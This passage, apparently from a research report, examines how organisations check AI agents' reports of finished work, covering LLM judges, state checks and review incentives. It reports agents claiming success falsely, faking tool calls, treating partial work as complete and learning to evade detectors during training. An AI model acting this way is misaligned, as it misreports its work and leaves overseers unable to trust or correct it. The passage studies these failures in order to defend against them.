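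The judges in Advani's study were older models, and the choice of model makes a large difference. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 cases in which a judge had to decide whether an agent's output met a single requirement. The scores are for balanced accuracy, the same average of two rates, on a scale from 0 to 100. On coding work, where the judge read the whole record, scores ranged from 61.7 for Llama-3.1-8B to 89.4 for GPT-5.4. Human annotators scored 90.5 against the final labels. On research reports, which were much shorter, the best model scored 94.7 and the annotators 94.5. The researchers had removed requirements that were ambiguous or that the available evidence couldn't settle, so everyday cases may be harder.

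The studies also differed in how much each verdict covered. Advani's judges gave one verdict on a whole task, which may involve several actions and rules, while FaithDetector assessed individual claims. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy on coding work fell, often by ten points or more, for every model they tried when one request contained four or five requirements instead of one. A judge that checks many things at once may miss the one that failed.

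Access to evidence probably matters too. A coding record often contains the changed code and the test output, so a judge can check claims against them. A customer-service transcript shows what the tools returned, but the judge cannot query the company's database to see what changed.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, distinguishes judges that only read what they are given from judges that also carry out checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting files. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of such checks on 155 tasks involving web searches, databases, files and office software. Judges that could use tools to inspect the environment scored 0.13 higher on average on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Their average was still only 0.72, so access to evidence does not ensure that a judge finds the relevant parts or interprets them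 correctly.

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an AI judge could generally tell from the record of tool calls alone when an agent had claimed success without doing the task. One task was to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. This finding is less precise than Advani's because it is not stated as an error rate.

No experiment has varied the model, the question and the evidence separately on the same reports, so their relative importance is unknown. The safest approach for an organisation choosing a judge is to use a recent model, ask about one claim at a time and supply the record. The organisation should also test the judge on its own reports, since Advani's results show how badly a plausible arrangement can perform.

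Sometimes a program can establish the facts, so an AI judge only has to classify the report's wording. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave the judge the agent's report and told it which files the agent had left unopened, but did not give it the transcript. A company could check what it tells customers about refunds the same way, by giving a judge the ledger entry and the message.

### Errors that several tools share

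Asking the same judge again removes only its random errors. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and that further votes could not correct errors the model made consistently. Asking a different model is more likely to help. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding work. In coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

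One common mistake the AI judges made was to treat partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. This is a serious weakness in a judge of work reports, because the most common false claims in Yang and colleagues' sample also treated partial success as complete. For example, if an agent updates one form and reports that the whole page works, a judge may find evidence of the update and accept the whole claim.

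A judge and a classifier can also both fail when the text or the record is misleading. In a small test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite 50 admissions of failure as confident claims of success, leaving the record of actions unchanged. All 50 runs were now false successes, but the classifier rated only 10 as more likely false than not. Two AI judges each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 cases they assessed. If an agent fakes its tool calls, as METR found in the Hugging Face incident, even a judge that reads the record carefully may accept the report. A state check that queries the live system avoids this problem.

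### When one agent passes on another's claims

An orchestrating agent divides a task among subagents and, as noted earlier, may pass on their claims without checking them. A false claim can then spread quickly. *PCM* (2026) notes that once one agent accepts the claim, it becomes a premise for every agent that works from the result. In experiments in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could keep repeating false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left the discussion. Adding agents with no first-hand evidence made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but the group became uncertain instead of reaching the right one. Agreement among several agents is therefore weak evidence if they all rely on the same source.

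An AI judge can miss a false claim that came from a subagent. Suppose a subagent falsely reports that all tests pass, and the orchestrator repeats this to the user. A judge that compares the final report with only the orchestrator's record may accept the claim because the subagent's message appears to support it. To detect the error, the judge needs the subagent's own record, including the test output.

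*PCM* proposes that agents send evidence with their messages. An agent's tool calls go through a separate service that the agent cannot control, and the service signs a record of what happened. The receiving agent can then check a claim such as "the refund went through" against that record. An ordinary digital signature on the message would prove only who sent it, so a dishonest agent could still sign a false statement. Small gaps in the design, such as letting an agent choose the names of its own calls, could allow it to prove a false claim.

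### Training an agent against a detector

Developers could use a detector's verdicts to train agents to report more accurately, but an agent could instead learn to claim too little or to write false claims that the detector misses. If training reinforces the missed claims, the detector will find fewer false claims, but the reports will still contain them.

Yang and colleagues warn of this risk, and similar things have happened with other automated graders. They mention Qwen-AgentWorld, which learned to add assurances of success, and SALMON, whose assistant began to say that its own answers were helpful or perfect. SALMON's developers had to add a rule against this. Neither case involved a detector of false work reports, so it is unknown how quickly agents would learn to evade one.

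Yang and colleagues suggest testing for the problem by comparing three reports on the same work record: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should receive the same score for the task, but only the accurate one should score well for reporting. A developer should also keep a separate set of human-checked reports that is never used in training. If the detector raises fewer alarms after training but people find as many false claims as before, the agent has learned to avoid the detector.

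### Combining the tools

The tools are most useful when the ones that give the strongest evidence come first. For example, a company whose agent handles refunds and writes to customers about them can run a state check after every action with real consequences, which here means every refund, cancellation and change of account details. The check compares the ledger with the report and stops the case from closing if they differ. It should run whether or not the report looks suspicious, because a lookup takes few resources and confident wording doesn't affect its result.

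Lookups cannot settle many claims, such as "I explained the fare rules" or "I reviewed the customer's earlier complaints". A detector can rank the reports containing these claims so that reviewers start with the most suspicious and continue for as long as the expected-loss rule justifies. A classifier is cheap enough to score all of these reports, and an AI judge with access to the record can then check the higher-ranked ones claim by claim. In Advani's data, combining a classifier's scores with a judge's raised AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.86, so the company should run a trial to see whether the judge is worth its cost before adopting it.

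The company also has to decide what to do when its tools give conflicting results. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an agent that sends a slide deck to an email group, as requested. A judge that reads only the record finds nothing wrong, but a verifier that queries the email system finds that the group includes someone outside the organisation. The combined system reports harm if either finds it. This rule suits payments and private data, where missing a problem is much worse than an unnecessary review. For low-stakes reports, it may produce more alarms than reviewers can handle.

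A person should make the final judgment on any statement that acceptance depends on, even if no tool has flagged it. If the company is about to pay a large claim because the agent reports that it verified the customer's identity, someone should inspect the identity check itself. Yang and colleagues likewise describe FaithDetector as support for a reviewer, who checks the evidence and keeps the authority to decide.

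The company should retest the ranking on a fresh sample whenever it changes its agent's model, because agents' language changes. A classifier that Advani trained on runs by 2024 models scored only 0.73 on runs by newer ones.

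## Incentives that favour acceptance, and how to change them

Every check described so far takes someone's time, and that person often gains little from it. In the model by Huang and colleagues described earlier, one worker both delegates a task and decides how carefully to check it. Organisations usually divide these roles. One employee has an agent do the task and forwards its report, a second reviews the report, a manager counts the task as complete, and a customer or another department later discovers any mistake. The table shows what each has at stake.

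| Person | If the reviewer accepts the report | If the reviewer challenges it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Closes the task and starts another | Has to reopen the work or defend it |
| Reviewer | Clears an item from the queue | Spends time on a check that usually finds nothing |
| Manager | Can count the task as complete | Still has an open task, and perhaps a missed target |
| Later user | Gets the result sooner, but bears the loss if the report is false | Waits longer, but is less likely to inherit a mistake |

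Only the person who later uses a report clearly benefits from a careful check, and that person rarely takes part in the decision to accept it. For the reviewer, the effort of checking is certain and immediate, while blame for accepting a false report may come months later or never.

### A target that rewarded acceptance

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request merges only after it passes the company's approval process, so the target rewarded acceptance as well as output.

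*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI use had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

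The company's total number of pull requests grew faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The next table shows the effect on review for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The counts are approximate and combine the published growth figure and review rates.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
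| A human reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures don't show how many reviews were superficial. But the median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, as one would expect if reviewers had run out of time. Suppose a team used to spend 15 minutes on each of 100 reviews a week, or 25 hours in total. With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each spending the same total time as before, and 3.1 times as many reviews, it would have just over seven minutes for each review.

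### Two readings of the flat rates

The usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that were merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. He et al. describe both rates as stable.

The company may have lost little by cutting back on human review, either because the automated reviewers caught the faults that people would have caught or because the earlier human reviews had found few serious faults. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository during the one or two weeks after an AI-written change merged, which supports this reading.

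Alternatively, these rates might have stayed flat even if more faulty code had got through. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, so lenient review can keep it high while quality falls. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it. Neither rate captures faults that take months to appear, or code that works but is hard to maintain. The researchers also estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no records of when each fault first appeared, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

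The researchers conclude that the data count against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out slower damage. This seems right, so a manager can't cite the flat rates as evidence that human review is unnecessary. The study covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets. The target applied to everyone from the same date, so the fall in human review may have had other causes. The researchers did not check whether the accounts that came with the pull requests were true.

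*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined human review in public software projects from 224 organisations, counting a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. The review rate was about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI and typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. A study by He and colleagues similarly found that AI-written pull requests were no less likely to receive human review than others by the same author in the same month. Reviewers may therefore be as willing to look at AI-written work as at any other, but unable to keep up with the people who send the most.

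*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI in the open-source projects it covers closed without explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Reviewing AI-written code can take longer than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written changes needed no more rounds but took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The target counted the extra output but not the extra work for reviewers.

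### Completion rates built from the agents' own reports

Many organisations track the share of tasks their agents complete. If the figure comes from the agents' reports, every false claim of success raises it. Counting the success claims of Advani's customer-service agents would have given a completion rate of about 89%, although the agents completed only 82% of the tasks. This calculation depends on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate from these data.

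The gap can be much larger. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in every run, so a dashboard that counted submissions would have shown 100%, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

Such a dashboard can also lead an organisation to choose the worse agent. Suppose one agent completes 80% of its tasks and reports every failure, while another completes 70% and reports 60% of its failures as successes. The dashboard shows 80% for the first and 88% for the second. A manager comparing them has no reason to question the result, because an investigation could only lower the completion rate of the agent they prefer.

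### The social cost of doubting a colleague

An AI-written report often reaches the reader through a colleague, and questioning it can seem like an accusation. In 2025, researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp coined the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that passes for good work but lacks the substance to advance a task (MacLellan, 2025). They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, and that 40% of the workslop came from co-workers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

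According to BetterUp, respondents said that each case took them an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work. On these figures, a sender could save about an hour and a half but take up nearly two hours of a colleague's time. This is the survey's clearest sign that AI-generated work often saves time for the sender by making more work for someone else.

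These are estimates by respondents, who had to judge for themselves what AI had produced. The survey covers memos, slides and other content as well as accounts of completed work. BetterUp sells leadership coaching and presents its own product as the solution alongside the survey results. A cost of $186 per employee per month would come to about $22 million a year in a company of 10,000, but BetterUp puts the annual cost at about $9 million. The two figures agree only if the monthly cost applies just to the roughly 40% of employees who received workslop.

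In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), about half the respondents considered colleagues who sent workslop less creative, capable or reliable. Someone who asks whether a colleague checked an AI-written report therefore questions that colleague's competence. It may be easier to accept the report or quietly fix it, but then the sender doesn't learn of the problem and has no reason to stop sending such work.

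### Auditors who look and find nothing

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, because their job includes questioning accounts that usually turn out to be correct. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 89 experienced auditors rated a fictional junior colleague named Sam. One division of Sam's client had reported 7% more revenue, although its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about a fifth. Sam investigated and went over budget. Some auditors read that Sam had found a serious error in the accounts, and the others that there was an innocent explanation.

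Sam's average rating was 3.26 when he found an error and 1.65 when he didn't, on a scale from −5 to +5 where 0 meant he had met expectations. The evidence that prompted the investigation was the same in both versions. An earlier experiment with 96 auditors produced almost the same averages. Brazel and colleagues also tried explaining in the budget file why Sam had done the extra work, but this did not narrow the gap.

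They describe the lower rating as a penalty, but it was still above "met expectations". The experiment also had no version in which Sam ignored the warning sign. It therefore shows that evaluators give more credit for a check that finds something, but not that an auditor would do better by skipping the check.

The effect could be stronger for people who check AI-written reports. If 7% of an agent's success claims are false, even a perfect reviewer will find nothing in 93 of every 100 checks. A reviewer who checks a random sample also lacks the clear reason to investigate that Sam had. On the other hand, an auditor's questions can strain relations with a client. An agent won't resent being doubted, although the colleague who forwarded its report might.

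### Project managers who pass on good news

People also distort their own reports when bad news could harm them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* gives the example of HealthCare.gov, a US government website for buying health insurance that had severe problems when it opened in October 2013. Some lawmakers said Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track. But an outside consulting firm had warned of many of the problems in March, and some White House officials reportedly received a briefing on its findings in April.

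One of the studies behind the article surveyed 561 managers of IT projects about selective reporting, which can make a project look better or worse than it is. Making it look better lowered the quality of the managers' reports, and projects with better reporting tended to perform better. Managers' tendency to report selectively depended partly on how powerful the executive receiving the report was, how much they trusted that executive, and how well the executive communicated. These links are statistical, so they are only limited evidence that changing one of these factors would make reports more honest.

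The person who receives a report can be part of the problem. The doctoral thesis *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* uses "deaf effect" for cases where a project manager fails to hear, ignores or overrules bad news and continues on a failing course. An accurate report of failure does not help an organisation whose managers respond this way.

An agent has no career to protect, so fear of an executive doesn't explain its false reports, and a friendlier executive won't make it more honest. But the employee who forwards the report has the same motives as a project manager to give the executive good news. The agent's report makes this easier, because the employee can pass on the good news in the agent's words without saying anything they know to be false.

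### The report Deloitte delivered to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that do not exist. The department accepted and published the report.

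An outsider, an academic who works on welfare, found the errors in Deloitte's report and told a journalist, who contacted the department. Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) says Christopher Rudge identified the errors as "hallucinations", false information generated by an AI model. Deloitte admitted using generative AI to produce the report.

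Region reported that DEWR replaced the report on 3 October with a version that left out more than a dozen of the errors. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR's secretary and took responsibility for "the fact that appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's value. The Department of Finance asked the firm for further information. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make more corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

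The incentives here were similar to those around an agent's report on its own actions, although the false references were errors in the work itself and a consulting firm, rather than the AI system, reported to the client. Deloitte could complete the contract by delivering the report, and the department could publish the review it had commissioned by accepting that report. Each could also assume that the other had checked the references. The academic knew the subject and had no contract to complete.

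An hour of staff time, enough to look up 20 references at three minutes each, would have cost little by comparison. Deloitte's apology also shows that an organisation can have a review process and still send out work that hasn't been through it.

### Naming the person who accepts the work

If several people handle a report, an organisation can name one of them to accept it. That person records which claims they checked, what evidence they used and what remains unverified. In the Deloitte case, such a record could have shown whether anyone had looked up the references before publication.

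Making someone responsible may not be enough to make them check. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which automated aids sometimes failed, and varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots may already feel so responsible that a reminder adds little, so the result may not apply to an office worker approving refunds.

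People can also fail to check even when they know they should. In *Automation*, Skitka and colleagues gave half of 80 students an automated aid for a simulated flying task and told them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate. On the six occasions when the instruments contradicted the aid's instruction, these students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times.

The named person also needs the power to stop the work. Someone who can't stop a payment, or has no time to examine it, can be blamed for a mistake they couldn't prevent. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, in which work can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective one, in which a rejection blocks the next step. An organisation can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless test change and seeing whether the system still deploys it.

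### Paying for checks and crediting those that find nothing

Judging by Huang and colleagues' model, paid checking time could help. In the earlier example, a check took 0.8 units of the worker's effort and had an expected benefit of 0.6 units to the worker and 1.3 to the organisation. If the organisation paid the worker the equivalent of 0.3 units per check, the worker would gain 0.1 units overall. The organisation would still gain about 0.8 units, after subtracting the payment and the 0.24 units it loses through the worker's effort.

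This works only if the worker does the check, which the organisation may not be able to observe. Huang and colleagues also find that changing a worker's incentives can help the organisation up to a point and then harm it, so the effect of a payment is hard to predict without a trial. The simplest version of this remedy is to include review hours in the plan. An organisation that expects its agents to triple its output can estimate the extra hours of checking before it sets that target. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance what can go through without human review.

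Rewarding people for checks that find nothing is harder than it sounds. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments with auditors and accounting students:

- Among 112 working auditors, those who read that they had earlier received a reward for a reasonable investigation that found nothing were less likely to act on a new warning sign. They seemed to regard the reward as luck and didn't want to risk losing what they had gained.
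- A second experiment found the same pattern in 36 working auditors, but the opposite in 52 graduate students, who became more likely to follow up.
- Among 71 students, those who read that their supervisor consistently supported such investigations were better at identifying warning signs and more likely to investigate them.

The students' different response suggests that the auditors had learned at work not to expect support. The experiments used written scenarios, and only students took part in the one on consistent support, so it is uncertain whether such support would change experienced employees. In later research reported by NC State, auditors who had been rewarded for scepticism were more willing to reward it in junior staff, so the practice may spread.

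This evidence suggests that a standing rule would work better than an occasional bonus for AI-written reports. A manager can credit every check the organisation's policy requires, whatever the result. When a reviewer goes beyond the policy, the manager can decide whether the check was reasonable before learning what it found. The manager would then judge the check without the information that lowered Sam's rating, although Brazel and colleagues did not test this approach.

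### Planting errors to measure reviewers

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in some of the reports they receive. Several experiments described earlier used planted errors, including the one in which physicians reviewed messages to patients. These experiments show that the method can measure detection, but they didn't test whether reviewers in an organisation become more careful when they know some errors are planted. Reviewers might, because people tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare, and planting makes errors less rare.

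The results can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If they catch half the planted errors and find 30 real ones, they probably missed about 30 more. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Planting an obviously wrong total would make reviewers look better than they are. A claim that partly finished work is complete is a better choice, because this was the most common kind of false claim in the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied.

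A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, at 95% confidence. Catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to about 40% to 60%. Most organisations will therefore learn more by measuring a whole team than by ranking individuals. The measured rate can replace the guess for d in the expected-loss rule.

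Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. Managers also need to tell reviewers that errors are being planted, and why. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes IT projects in which teams considered the auditors' scrutiny unfair and reported defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the teams more defensive. Planted errors could start the same cycle if managers use them to catch people out.

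### Counting outcomes instead of reports

An organisation can also require more than an agent's report before it counts a task as complete. In the system Jarmak proposes, an agent's report can move a task only as far as "outcome ready". The task becomes complete only when independent evidence, such as a state check or a workflow test, confirms the result.

With this change, an agent or employee gains nothing from a false report of success, at least on this measure. The two imaginary agents on the dashboard would score 80% and 70%, and the manager would choose the better one. Nobody seems to have tested how much the change improves reporting in a company. Unlike the other remedies, though, it doesn't depend on reviewers becoming more careful, because false reports no longer affect the figure that managers watch.

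The choice of outcome still matters. A merged pull request shows that a change passed the approval process, but the change may not work. A count of issued refunds doesn't show how many went to customers who weren't entitled to them. Some outcomes, such as a reliable monthly billing run, take weeks to confirm, so the dashboard needs a separate figure for tasks reported complete but not yet confirmed. If that figure keeps growing, the organisation is producing work faster than it can check it.

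### When sign-off becomes a ritual

Any of these remedies can become a formality. A named person can approve every report without reading it, a reviewer can use paid checking time to do other work, and credit for checks that find nothing can reward cursory checks. The rules may make matters worse if later readers see the signature and assume that someone checked the report.

Approval records can give some warning that reviews add little. A reviewer might approve long reports within seconds, or reject none in a year although a random recheck finds that 5% are wrong. Neither sign is conclusive, because a quick approval may be reasonable for a report that matters little, and a reviewer may settle problems informally before approving. Planting errors in reports is a more direct test, because it shows whether reviewers approve false reports about as often as true ones.

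The remedy may be to require fewer approvals. If a team has time to check only 40 of its 200 weekly reports properly, requiring approval for all 200 encourages people to approve most of them unread. It would be more honest to choose the 40 to check by expected loss and mark the other 160 as unchecked, so that whoever uses them next knows.
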